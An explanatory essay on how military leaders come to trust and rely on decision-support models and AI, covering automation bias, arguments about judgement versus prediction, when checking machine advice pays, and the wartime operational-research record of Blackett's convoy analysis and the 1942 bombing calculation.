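# How defence leaders came to trust models and AI, and what still limits their reliance on them

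## Trust, reliance and the kinds of advice machines give commanders

Armed forces have taken advice from mathematical models since the 1940s. They began with operational research (called operations research in the US), which uses data and mathematics to improve military operations. They later added computer simulations of battles, programs that apply the rules of human experts and, more recently, software that learns from data. Most of these tools are decision support systems, which give a person information, forecasts or recommendations but leave the decision to that person. Autonomous weapons differ in that they select and attack targets without further human input.

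Planners now use such software for a great deal of repetitive analysis. Leaders have been slower to rely on it for decisions where an error would be serious and hard to reverse, such as a strike, a campaign plan or a major force cut. The word "AI" often confuses arguments about whether they are right to hesitate. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that critics use the term for systems with little in common, and so extend objections about one system to others where they don't apply. The word "trust" causes at least as much confusion, and "leaders" also needs defining.

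### Who the leaders are

The US chain of command for operations runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense to the combatant commanders, four-star officers who each direct forces from several services (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026). The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who include the heads of the services, advise the President but command no operations. In Britain, ministers sit above a "Quad" made up of the Permanent Secretary (the top civil servant), the Chief of the Defence Staff, the National Armaments Director and the Chief of Defence Nuclear, according to the 2025 update of the Ministry of Defence's *How Defence Works* (2015).

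The staff below all of them filter what reaches the top. According to the Center for Army Lessons Learned, staff officers following the US Army's planning procedure seek out information, judge how it affects each course of action (one candidate plan put before a commander) and build it into their recommendations. A general may therefore see a model's output only as a line in a briefing, and would then be relying largely on trust in the officer giving the briefing.

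Generals and ministers rarely take part in experiments, so most of the evidence comes from other people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, openly acknowledged as a proxy for officers. Their average age was under 23. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) studied officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them between 36 and 55. They are a closer match, because the country will draw its generals and admirals from their ranks. Samples from outside the military resemble commanders less than either group does. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and found that 20 relied on novices.

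In 2022 the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared experiments on political elites with the same experiments on ordinary citizens. Only 19 of 162 differences between the groups were statistically significant, which is some reason to think that elites respond much as other people do. But Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, raised the possibility that many of those experiments had no effect on either group, in which case the groups' agreement shows little. Operators and ministers also do different jobs. An operator may have seconds to judge one radar track, while a minister may have days and several advisers who disagree. Evidence about operators therefore only suggests how ministers might behave.

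### One fuel delivery, five kinds of system

Planning fuel deliveries is among the oldest uses of military models. In 1954 George Dantzig and Ray Fulkerson showed how to find the smallest number of tankers that could deliver Navy fuel on a fixed schedule, as Alderson and Dell (2025) recount in *The Military Bulk Fuel Distribution Problem*. Every kind of system can also be tried on this problem, which makes it useful for comparing them.

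Suppose an army must get 150,000 litres a day to the front over two roads. The northern road can carry 100,000 litres, and each thousand takes two truck-hours. The southern road can carry 120,000, at three truck-hours per thousand.

An optimisation model searches for the best plan that the limits allow. Write *n* and *s* for the thousands of litres on each road. The task is then to make

2*n* + 3*s*

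as small as possible, while *n* + *s* is at least 150, *n* is at most 100 and *s* is at most 120. The program fills the cheap road and sends the rest south: *n* = 100, *s* = 50, for 350 truck-hours. No permitted plan costs less. The user can inspect every number here and can also ask what would change the answer. Room for one more thousand litres on the northern road, for instance, would save one truck-hour. Working models have the same skeleton with far more flesh on it. *The Military Theater Distribution Network Design Problem* includes limits on what ports and distribution centres can handle, and tests how sensitive the plan is to selected inputs.

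The program can't supply the goal, though. In *Fuel Distribution*, Klusmann, a Marine Corps engineer, argues that the Marines need to trade efficiency for resilience, or find some blend of the two. In the example, a planner who fears losing a road might insist that neither carries more than half the fuel. The answer then becomes 75 on each road, at 375 truck-hours. Whether the added resilience is worth 25 extra truck-hours depends on the enemy and can't be worked out from the algebra.

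A combat simulation takes a plan and computes how events might unfold under assumptions about the forces and their effects. If the analyst assumes that attacks close the northern road one day in ten, the two plans deliver similar daily averages, 140,000 litres for the cheap plan and 142,500 for the even split. But on days when the road is closed, the front gets 50,000 litres under the cheap plan and 75,000 under the even split. A full simulation would move convoys hour by hour, draw attacks at random, halt tanks that run out of fuel, and repeat the run hundreds of times to give a range of outcomes. Users can read the assumptions and replay a run, but in a model with thousands of interacting assumptions they often can't tell which ones drove the result, and "one day in ten" may have been a guess. Models therefore need validation, which means checking that they represent the real world well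 enough for their intended use.

An expert system reaches its conclusions by applying rules. A logistics officer might specify that a road within reach of enemy guns should be used only at night, and that a road usable only at night has half its normal capacity. If a user enters that guns can reach the northern road, the program will cut that road's load to 50,000 litres and send 100,000 by the southern road. A well-made system can print the rules it applied, so a sceptical colonel can dispute any of them. Mayer (2023) writes in *Trusting machine intelligence* that such systems are strongest in well-defined settings with predictable rules. If the southern road floods and no rule covers floods, the program will still plan as if the road were dry.

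Engineers train a machine-learning classifier on examples instead of writing rules for it. To classify roads, they collect several thousand drone photographs, label each one "open" or "blocked", and run a training procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers, perhaps millions of them, until its answers mostly match the labels. Given this morning's photograph of the southern road, the classifier returns a score, say 0.9 for "open". The staff can look at the photograph themselves and ask for the training pictures and the error rate on pictures kept out of training, but they can't tell from the internal numbers why the classifier gave that score. Mayer calls such systems brittle because they are good at the application they learned but inflexible elsewhere, so an error rate from summer photographs is a poor guide to the same road under snow.

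A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment, using patterns from an enormous body of writing. It can turn a stack of situation reports into a well-written fuel order. The user can and should check the order against the reports, because a fluent order can still include a bridge that doesn't exist. The model will also explain its plan on request, but the explanation is more generated text and may not match the computation that produced the plan. If the model instead writes out the optimisation problem above and passes it to a solver, staff can check the arithmetic line by line, though they may still not learn why the model left out a third road.

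Real products combine these kinds of advice. According to Wood and colleagues, Palantir's MetaConstellation includes image recognition, language processing, alerts based on rules the user sets and a box for questions in plain English. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which US forces use to fuse data, find targets and plan strikes, also combines several tools. An officer who trusts "the system" may have good reason to trust one part of it but no good reason to trust another.

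### A ladder of uses

The same software can be used for low-stakes or high-stakes work. Mayer divides military AI into data analysis, autonomous systems and decision support, and argues that the danger of misplaced trust grows in that order. Within decision support, Wood and colleagues distinguish programs that process intelligence from programs that nominate targets. They note that both may make the same mistake, but that it matters more when the program nominates targets because of what people do with the output. The uses can be roughly ranked by the usual consequences of an error.

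| Use | Example | What an error usually costs |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting data | Picking out vehicles in drone footage | An analyst's time, or a missed vehicle |
| Scheduling | Assigning tankers to roads and hours | Late fuel, which the next convoy can often make good |
| Warning | Alerting staff to a coming shortage or attack | A false alarm, or a surprise |
| Recommending a strike | Naming a building as a target | Deaths that nobody can undo |
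| Recommending a campaign plan | Ranking courses of action for a whole theatre | Many lives, perhaps the war |

There are exceptions, since a false warning of nuclear attack could be worse than any mistaken strike. The rungs are also connected, so a vehicle that a classifier mislabels at the bottom may appear as a target near the top. Mayer similarly argues that trust is cumulative, because a commander who accepts a machine's plan has also accepted, knowingly or not, the machine's reading of the sensor data beneath it.

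### Trust, reliance and the four outcomes

Trust is a person's expectation that a system will perform as needed when something is at stake. Reliance is acting on the system's output. The distinction goes back to an influential review by Lee and See, *Trust in automation* (2004), which treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and people act on that intention only if circumstances permit. A planner may trust the fuel program but not use it because there is no time to enter the data. Raees and Papangelis point out that a person may also have to rely on a system without trusting it much, and Lushenko says his war-college officers may have no choice about adopting AI if policymakers and their superiors direct it.

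Not everyone distinguishes trust from reliance. Lushenko defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one perceives that it will perform reliably, which includes both the attitude and the behaviour. His survey, however, asks officers to rate their trust on a five-point scale, which measures only the attitude.

Trust in a system should match how reliable it is at the task in hand. Trust that does so is called calibrated; Lee and See call an excess overtrust and a shortfall distrust. They add that trust should also distinguish between levels of capability. Someone who has the same middling confidence in the road classifier in July and in January has missed a large change in what it can do. Calibration is hard to maintain because people tend to expect machines to be nearly perfect and then, as Mayer reports, fall into distrust after seeing errors.

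When there is a right answer to compare with, each piece of advice has four possible outcomes. Kahn and colleagues coded their experiment this way:

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| **Advice is wrong** | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice when the person could have known it was wrong. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right or more reliable than the alternative. Both terms suggest a state of mind, but the table records only behaviour. An officer who rejects a correct fuel estimate may distrust the program or may just feel sure of her own figure, and Kahn and colleagues concede that their design can't separate the two. Because bias requires that the person could have known better, they counted cases of it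 only in the easier rounds of an aircraft-recognition task, where participants could check the answer by eye.

Some failures fit the table badly. When an operator does nothing because the machine raised no alarm, researchers also class the omission as automation bias, although there was no advice to follow. If standing procedures tell officers to accept the machine's answer more readily than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors fall in the bottom-left cell, but Kahn and colleagues would attribute them to the organisation rather than to operator bias.

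A single case also can't settle whether someone's judgement was poor. If a fuel program is right nine times in ten, an officer is right seven times in ten, and she can't tell when the program is wrong, the sensible policy is to follow it every time, even though it will give her the wrong figure one time in ten. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn therefore define automation bias as relying on a machine more than its overall reliability justifies.

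### Why usage, stated trust and behaviour come apart

Usage figures count accounts, log-ins or queries. They are easy to collect, and a ministry can raise them by issuing an order. A planner who opens the fuel program every morning because regulations require it, then does the sum again on paper, is counted as a frequent user even if they don't rely on the program's answer.

Questionnaires measure trust as an attitude, but they have their own problems. In *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2024), Scharowski, Brühlmann and colleagues had 1,485 people rate trustworthy and untrustworthy AI on the field's most common trust questionnaire. Its designers had assumed one scale, but the answers fitted two, trust and distrust, so a single score can hide the fact that an officer feels a good deal of both. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which a person's general propensity to trust did not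 predict reliance on AI. Lushenko warns that service members' trust may also be partly a performance, because leaders set the norms by which subordinates adopt new tools.

People who report more trust in AI can still rely on it less. In a study by Kahn and colleagues, cadets scored slightly higher on trust in AI than civilians of similar age, but changed their answers less often after receiving advice.

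Watching what people do is better evidence, provided somebody records enough of it. Many experiments report a switch rate, the share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice. Two officers who each revise 20 of 100 fuel estimates have the same switch rate, even if one replaces 20 bad estimates with good ones and the other replaces 20 good estimates with bad ones. To tell them apart, researchers need each officer's first estimate, the machine's advice, the final decision and the true requirement. They can then calculate two fractions, which Raees and Papangelis describe as relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched when they began wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their answer when they began right and the advice was wrong.

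The true fuel requirement is usually known within a day or so, but it may never be clear whether a campaign plan was the right choice, because nobody sees how the rejected plan would have gone.

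## Arguments for treating routine analysis and grave decisions differently

According to two influential arguments, grave decisions differ from routine analysis in more than how easily the result can be checked afterwards. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that AI makes people more important in war, because machines can now make predictions easily but decisions also need other things that war makes scarce. Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, go further, arguing that machine learning cannot do the kind of reasoning that command requires.

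### Cheap prediction and scarce judgement

An earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020), divided a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction here means using available information to fill in what is missing, so software that labels a truck in a photograph is predicting, just like software that forecasts fuel use. Judgement means deciding how much each possible outcome is worth. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) gives the example of an umbrella. A forecast can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry the umbrella depends on how much its owner minds getting wet and how much she minds carrying it. Choosing between the cheap fuel plan and the even split takes the same kind of judgement.

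The next premise is economic. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that when prediction gets cheaper, organisations make more predictions and so need more good data and more judgement about what to do with the results, much as people buy more butter when bread gets cheaper. But the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb find that prediction and judgement complement each other only as long as the judgement isn't too difficult. In complex settings, they add, much depends on whether better prediction allows an organisation to automate the decision.

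That depends on whether people can make the judgement in advance. If a commander can say exactly what should happen in each kind of case, a machine can apply that judgement thousands of times, and power moves to the top of the organisation. If the cases vary too much for that, somebody has to judge each one, and junior people make more of the decisions.

Goldfarb and Lindsay's last premise is about war itself. Wars are rare, enemies hide and lie, and allies and political factions disagree about what they are fighting for. War therefore tends to supply poor data and contested aims. Their essay sorts military tasks accordingly:

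| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines do best: logistics and administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together: intelligence and planning | People do best: strategy and command |

Neither side of this table shows how serious an error would be. A missile-defence battery makes grave decisions, but its commander can specify many of them beforehand. A village dispute may matter little to a campaign but still involve little data and hard judgement. The argument supports caution about grave decisions only because the gravest ones, made at the top of a campaign, usually also involve poor data and disputed aims.

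Lindsay later compared war with eight conditions under which, according to the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, machine learning works best. A fuel schedule meets most of them. Its inputs and outputs are clear, past deliveries supply data, feedback comes quickly and nobody needs a long chain of common-sense reasoning. A campaign meets none of these conditions. Lindsay finds only one condition easier to meet in war, a tolerance for error, and it doesn't hold in a hostage rescue or a nuclear operation. Machine learning also needs a problem that stays fairly stable, yet enthusiasts expect AI to speed war up. Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect that if AI gets good at solving one problem, a shrewd enemy will change the problem.

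Geography, shared infrastructure and custom constrain even hostile armies, and Lindsay thinks military AI can work where such constraints keep a problem stable.

### Reasoning from surprises

Hunter and Bowen base their case on the difference between induction and abduction. Induction goes from past cases to a general expectation. If convoys got through on 90 of the last 100 days, one will probably get through tomorrow. Abduction goes from a surprising fact to a possible explanation. Suppose enemy guns that have shelled the northern road every morning suddenly stop. The gunners may have run out of shells, moved to support an attack elsewhere, or paused to tempt a large convoy onto the road. The record of past mornings doesn't show why they stopped, so the commander has to think of possible explanations and act on one before anybody can confirm it.

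Hunter and Bowen argue that war demands abduction, while machine learning relies on induction, and that neither can replace the other. They conclude that more data and computing power won't solve the problem, and that it affects tactical command as well as strategy. They think critics who say only that winning at the board game Go isn't warfare are not pessimistic enough. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, retells an apocryphal story about the weakness of induction, in which officials fed data about the Vietnam War into a computer, asked when they would win, and returned after the weekend to a card that read, "You won in 1965."

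In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) takes nearly the opposite view and regards AI as particularly valuable for supporting abduction. He imagines software that flags a group of armoured vehicles because they are too spread out for defence but too irregular for attack. Soldiers guess that the formation is a feint or is protecting something valuable, such as air defences. They then set the software to look for radio signals and supply trucks that would fit either guess, and the assessment changes as evidence comes in.

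The example doesn't refute Hunter and Bowen, since the soldiers do the guessing. But Pfaff also expects AI systems to generate candidate explanations, and language models already do so. If asked why the guns fell silent, a current model will offer the explanations above, and probably others, along with the signs that would tell them apart. The model may only be recombining explanations that people once wrote down, as Hunter and Bowen could reply, but a commander cares whether the list is any good, and the way a system learned doesn't settle what it can produce. The claim that no amount of data or computing would help therefore looks weaker than it did in 2023. Only testing can show how well the models explain an enemy move with no precedent.

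### Fallible officers, costly delay and better models

Both arguments compare machines with a competent human commander, which may overstate how good human judgment is. People often present intuition as an inherent human advantage and therefore as a reason to keep direct control of high-stakes decisions (War Room, the Army War College's online journal, 2025). *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) tested such intuition in 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who made over 60,000 estimates of the chance that statements about world affairs were true. When they gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true only about 58% of the time. If they had expressed less certainty in every answer, 96% of them would have scored better.

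The surveyed officials gave quick answers, and careful staff work may go wrong in other ways. The study cites an analysis of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident. Two minutes of training also made the surveyed officials significantly less overconfident. The evidence is a stronger argument against trusting a general's gut feeling than against human analysis. It is also a problem for AI enthusiasts, because people with the same intuitions would have to check the machine's advice.

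The second reply is that a late decision can kill people just as a wrong one can. Lieutenant General Michael Groen, who then headed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Breaking Defense (2021) that AI wouldn't turn everybody into Napoleon, but that combat would move so fast that commanders without it "will always be behind". *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from ARI, which campaigns for a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions, accepts that autonomous systems bring speed and keep working when communications fail. But it argues that AI models are most fragile, and operators most prone to automation bias, in those same conditions.

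Models have also improved a great deal. Lindsay joked in 2023 that war "at machine speed" was ten years away and always would be. In September 2025 the US Air Force ran a simulated battle called DASH 3 with Canadian and British operators. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that human teams typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48% of which were viable. AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options were viable. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff added airfield closures and delays by hand.

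A viable plan may still serve a bad purpose. After an earlier round of tests, Major General Robert Claude said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that a human still has to decide whether an option is the right thing to do. Better models therefore weaken Goldfarb and Lindsay's premise about data more than their premise about judgement. Even if a model one day predicts the effects of bombing a bridge better than any general, whether to accept fifty civilian deaths to shorten a battle by a week will still depend on what a country values and on who has the right to decide for it.

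### When a check pays

A simple inequality puts these arguments on one scale. Let *p* be the probability that a piece of advice is right, *L* the cost of acting on wrong advice, *c* the cost of a check and *d* the probability that the check catches an error. Without a check, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. With one, the staff pay *c* every time and still suffer the errors that the check misses, so the expected loss is *c* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L*. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

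(1 − *p*)*dL* > *c*.

If the advice is right 99% of the time and a check catches 90% of errors, checking prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.9 × *L*, or 0.009*L*, where *L* is the loss from an error. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the loss from an error is more than about 111 times the burden of the check.

Suppose an officer needs half an hour to check a tanker schedule, and a bad schedule takes 20 hours to fix. Fixing an error takes 40 times as long as the check, which is below the threshold that would justify checking. The officer should therefore skip the check and accept the occasional mistake, which the next convoy can correct. Tanker planning software has the advantage of working on problems like this. If the program were right only 95% of the time, the threshold would fall to about 22 times and the check would be worthwhile.

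Suppose a system recommends striking a building, and hitting the wrong one would be 10,000 times as bad as losing the hour an analyst would spend on a check. The check is worthwhile if the system errs more than once in 9,000 recommendations. A system that is 99% reliable errs about once in 100, so its recommendation clearly warrants a check.

That assumes the target will wait. Suppose checking gives a missile launcher a one-in-twenty chance of escaping, and that its escape would be as bad as a mistaken strike. The expected harm from checking is then about a twentieth of *L*, so an error is only 20 times as harmful as the check. At 99% reliability, the commander should fire without checking. At 90%, the threshold is about 11, so checking is worthwhile again. Groen's argument about speed is, in effect, that *c* is large, while ARI replies that *p* and *d* fall in the situations where *c* rises.

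The inequality leaves out the harm that a check can do. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how US Navy pilots keep their hands off the F/A-18's control stick during a catapult launch, because correcting the computer makes a crash more likely. *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, by Sheridan and Parasuraman, allows for such harm in a fuller criterion for choosing between a person and a machine. The criterion requires the rates of missed failures and false alarms for both, the losses from wrong decisions and the gains from right ones.

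Checking can do more harm than good when the checker also rejects good advice. Suppose a checker catches 90% of errors but overturns 2% of good recommendations, and that wrongly rejecting a recommendation does as much harm, *L*, as wrongly accepting one. If the advice is right 99% of the time, the checker prevents an average of 0.009*L* of harm per decision and causes nearly 0.02*L*, so it makes things worse even if checking takes no time or money. The balance is often different for strikes, because a commander who wrongly holds fire may get another chance, while deaths from a mistaken strike can't be undone.

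*d* is not fixed either. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, warned that automating an industrial process can increase the problems with its human operator, who remains responsible for abnormal conditions. An officer who has approved 500 good recommendations in a row may stop looking closely at the next. If *d* falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the errors that get through rise from one per 1,000 recommendations to seven. Advice that nobody understands is even harder to check. A War on the Rocks article argues that advanced AI should shape operational and strategic command even though people often cannot understand its most decisive recommendations. If such systems do turn out to be that hard to understand, *d* will be lowest at the level of command where *L* is highest.

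### How many trials it takes to know *p*

These calculations require a value for *p*, and estimating it takes many trials. If a system errs 1% of the time, the chance that it completes *n* independent trials without an error is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at 299 trials. A tester therefore needs about 300 independent trials without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. If one error occurs, the requirement rises to about 470. Checking the strike on the building stopped being worthwhile when the system erred less than once in 9,000 recommendations, and showing that a system is that reliable would take about 27,000 trials without an error.

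An army that delivers fuel every day gets 300 results in ten months, though it learns less from them if many come from similar summer days. Wars rarely produce 300 comparable, thoroughly investigated strikes, and no army has fought 300 comparable campaigns. After 30 trials without an error, a tester can rule out only error rates above about 10%. A cautious commander would then set *p*, the probability that the advice is right, at 0.9 and check any advice if the loss from its failure would be more than about 11 times the loss from checking it.

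Simulated trials are plentiful, but they help only as far as the simulation resembles the war. Lindsay recounts how the computer scientist David Parnas resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's missile-defence programme. Parnas argued that no one could test the programme's battle software realistically before using it. Designers had to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, and the enemy could make some of those assumptions wrong during an attack. Parnas was writing about older programming methods, but his point about the enemy applies equally to a system that learns from data.

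A value for *p* can also go out of date when engineers change the software. In the Air Force's DASH 2 experiment, a single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, according to the Pentagon. An update could also lower the figure, and a commander can't tell which has happened from the old version's results.

It is also hard to decide what counts as an error in a plan or forecast. Pfaff points out that a failed plan may still have been the best one available, while a successful plan may rest on a spurious correlation. Researchers usually get round this by pooling many judgements. For example, generals who give themselves a 70% chance of winning should win about 70% of those battles. But *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* acknowledges that important events in national security are rare, which makes such statistics difficult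 to compile. Measures of reliability are therefore least informative about the advice for which *L* is greatest.

### Where routine work ends

The inequality also requires a value for *L*, and for routine work that value can be set too low. Suppose an analyst records in a database that a building is part of an enemy barracks. If the entry is wrong, somebody will usually just correct it. But years later, when the building has become a clinic, a targeting team finds the old entry. Similarly outdated data is the suspected cause of the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026.

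Suppose the harm from a wrong entry is normally ten times the burden of checking it, but one entry in 1,000 later supports a strike, where the harm from an error is a million times that burden. The average harm from a wrong entry is then about 1,010 times the burden of a check. This is far above the threshold of 111, so checking every entry is worthwhile, even though 999 out of 1,000 never support a strike.

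It would take less effort to recheck an entry only when somebody proposes to use it for a strike. This works only if the second check draws on new evidence, such as a recent photograph. A reviewer who looks the building up in the same database will get the same wrong information, so *d* is zero for that error, however senior the reviewer is.

Routine errors can also become grave at scale. A clerk's bad fuel schedule delays one convoy, but a flaw in a planning program that every brigade uses can delay all their convoys on the same morning.

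Experts don't agree on where command begins. Goldfarb and Lindsay use targeting error as an example of what happens when goals are clear but data is poor, but the outline of Hunter and Bowen's interview with the podcast Angry Planet includes the line "Targeting things is a command decision". Mayer concedes that his categories of military AI aren't completely distinct.

Lindsay suggests that organisations break decisions into parts and consider fully automating those they can specify completely in advance. That is sensible for a fuel schedule, whose parts are mostly used only as the planner intended. But intelligence data gets reused, often by people who don't know how carefully it was checked. It is therefore sounder to classify uses, rather than tasks, as routine or grave. A database entry that needs little scrutiny when a planner uses it to draw a map needs a great deal when a targeting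 team uses it to pick an aim point.

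## The historical record: operational research and systems analysis

Commanders rarely see enough comparable events to learn how reliable an adviser is, but the Battle of the Atlantic was an exception. Between 1939 and 1945, German submarines (U-boats) attacked the merchant ships that supplied Britain. The Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, kept records of hundreds of convoys (groups of merchant ships sailing under escort), and these records led to the best-known finding of wartime operational research.

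Before the Second World War, scientists worked on equipment and officers decided how to fight with it. Sir Henry Tizard, who led the scientific committee on air defence in the 1930s, recalled that senior officers in 1935 found the idea of scientists interfering in tactics "repugnant" (quoted in Waters, 2023, *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945*). The physicist Patrick Blackett did much to change their minds, first at the RAF's Coastal Command and then at the Admiralty.

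### From convoy records to a recommendation

Blackett set out his method in a 1941 note, reprinted in the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963). Analysts would take the records of an operation, such as six months of air attacks on U-boats, and work out what the attacks had achieved. They would then try to explain the results from the known performance of the weapons, and only then suggest changes in tactics. Blackett thought the first step was valuable by itself, because staffs often didn't know what their forces were achieving.

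An early success concerned the depth charges that aircraft dropped on U-boats. Crews set them to explode at 100 to 150 feet, the estimated depth of a U-boat that had dived about 50 seconds before the aircraft arrived. Few attacks did any damage. *Blackett's War*, McCue's review of Stephen Budiansky's history of the same name, explains how Blackett's colleague E. J. Williams saw the mistake. A U-boat that had been under for 50 seconds could have moved sideways in any direction, so crews had little hope of hitting it. They had a real chance only against boats that were slow to dive, which were still near the surface. Williams recommended a shallower setting and a tighter pattern of charges, and the share of successful attacks rose sharply. The change cost almost nothing, and Coastal Command could soon see whether it worked.

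Blackett's team was studying how much protection escort ships and aircraft gave convoys when it noticed that larger convoys lost a smaller share of their ships. In the records for 1941 and 1942, convoys of fewer than 40 ships, averaging 32, had lost 2.5% of their ships, while larger convoys, averaging 54, had lost 1.1%. That is about 0.8 of a ship per small convoy and 0.6 per large one, so the number of ships lost hardly depended on convoy size. If a convoy of *N* ships loses about *k* whatever its size, the risk to each ship is *k*/*N*, and doubling the convoy halves the risk.

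The finding contradicted naval doctrine, and it might have been a coincidence, because large convoys might have sailed in safer months. An explanation, which according to McCue another analyst supplied after the statistics, made it believable. A large convoy is little easier to find in the ocean than a small one, and a U-boat that gets among the ships sinks about the same number however many there are. Its chance of getting among them depends on how closely the escorts are spaced, and a larger convoy's escorts can be closer together. Lloyd, MacKay and Price (2025), in *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack*, give the example of merging four convoys and their escorts into one. The merged convoy covers four times the area but has only twice the perimeter, so its escorts are twice as close together.

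Before recommending larger convoys, Blackett asked himself what size of convoy he would want his children to cross the Atlantic in. The Admiralty took his advice, and convoys eventually grew to more than 60 merchant ships, according to *Safety in Numbers*.

Losses then fell dramatically, but that alone is weak evidence that he was right, because the Allies also added escorts, aircraft and better radar in 1943. Waters found cleaner evidence in records of the First World War. He had been puzzled that convoys between England and Egypt lost ships at exactly twice the rate of Atlantic convoys. Years later, an Admiralty scientist told him that the loss rate should vary inversely with convoy size. Waters checked and found that the Atlantic convoys had averaged 15 ships and the England–Egypt convoys 7.5.

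Blackett's advice was right partly because of how the Germans fought. U-boat captains usually slipped inside a convoy and picked out individual ships. Lloyd and colleagues simulated a tactic that the Admiralty had worried about as early as 1940 but the Germans never adopted, in which U-boats stay outside and fire salvos into the mass of ships. A bigger convoy is a denser target for those salvos. By their scaling argument, a ship in a convoy four times as large is half as vulnerable to attack from inside but twice as vulnerable to salvos from outside. In their simulation of convoy SC107, salvos sank 1.81 ships per U-boat present, against 1.07 in the real battle.

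### Why commanders listened

Quick answers probably helped operational research earn trust on many small questions, but the convoy result took much longer. Waters dates it to early 1943, more than a year after Blackett had moved to the Admiralty, and complains that printed data from 1918, stored in the basement of the same building, could have settled the question in hours.

Access seems to have mattered more. Blackett wanted signals, track charts and combat reports, which were too secret to leave the operations rooms, so the analysts had to go there. The head of a research section typically ranked only with a wing commander, below the heads of the staff branches he advised, but he could see the commander-in-chief whenever he needed to. Harold Larnder, who ran Coastal Command's section in 1943, compared its position to that of a court jester, who could say things nobody else would dare to.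 He also told his analysts to consult serving officers before drafting a report, and to send it up with the comments of every branch concerned. A commander's own staff had often agreed to a recommendation before he read it.

When analysts lost this closeness, their work suffered. Fighter Command's section briefly moved out of headquarters in 1943, and its work "soon fell below standard", according to the Air Ministry. At a meeting with no analyst present, Coastal Command decided to develop a 600-pound bomb to replace the depth charge, a decision the official history calls almost certainly a mistake.

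Most questions were also narrow, and advice on them threatened nobody's authority. In South-east Asia, analysts calculated how much range and load bombers would gain without camouflage paint, and saved one transport office two hours of clerical work a day. But Blackett said that the analysts had found the most important problems themselves, including convoy size, and they could hardly have done so from outside.

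Officers' trust in operational research had limits. Air Marshal Sir John Slessor called it "absolutely essential" to a modern air force, but rejected advice from Blackett and Williams to send more bombers on patrol over the Bay of Biscay. McCue quotes him as saying that nothing could be more misleading than to think one could forecast a battle "by doing sums". Air Vice-Marshal Donald Bennett, who led the RAF's Pathfinder squadrons, thought scientists set out to prove what they already believed.

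Support from the top helped too. Lloyd, in the thesis behind the convoy simulation, credits Churchill with overcoming senior commanders' reluctance. INFORMS's *10 Facts About the Origins of Operations Research* (2023) reports that in October 1942 General Henry Arnold, head of the US Army Air Forces, required his generals to include operational research teams, and that there were 26 such groups by the end of the war. Some of that growth reflects Arnold's order rather than trust.

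### The bombing calculation of 1942

Analysts had much less success in deciding where Britain's heavy bombers should go. Military History Now's *Slide Rule Strategy* (2023) recounts how Blackett assessed the value of very long-range aircraft, mostly American-made Liberators, in his convoy report. He estimated that one Liberator escorting convoys would save at least half a dozen merchant ships in a service life of about thirty sorties. If it were sent to bomb Berlin instead, it would drop less than 100 tons of bombs, destroy some houses and kill perhaps two dozen people.

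The RAF had already chosen, however. In February 1942 the Air Staff ordered Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. Six weeks later Lord Cherwell, a physicist and Churchill's personal adviser, sent the Prime Minister a short calculation in support. Judging by German raids on British towns, he reckoned that a ton of bombs on a built-up area made 100 to 200 people homeless. A bomber would drop about 40 tons before it was lost, and Britain expected to build 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. If half their bombs fell on Germany's 58 largest towns, that came to

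10,000 × 40 × ½ = 200,000 tons,

enough to make 20 to 40 million people homeless. About 22 million lived in those towns. Cherwell thought this would break the people's spirit.

Tizard and Blackett disputed the inputs, arguing that factories wouldn't build that many bombers in time and that crews couldn't find their targets that reliably. A 1941 inquiry, prompted by Cherwell himself, had found that only about one in three crews who reported attacking a target had come within five miles of it. Tizard judged the damage estimate five times too high and Blackett six times, though after the war Blackett put the error at a factor of ten. The assumption that losing their homes would break people's morale had even less support, since scientists who surveyed Hull and Birmingham had found no sign of panic.

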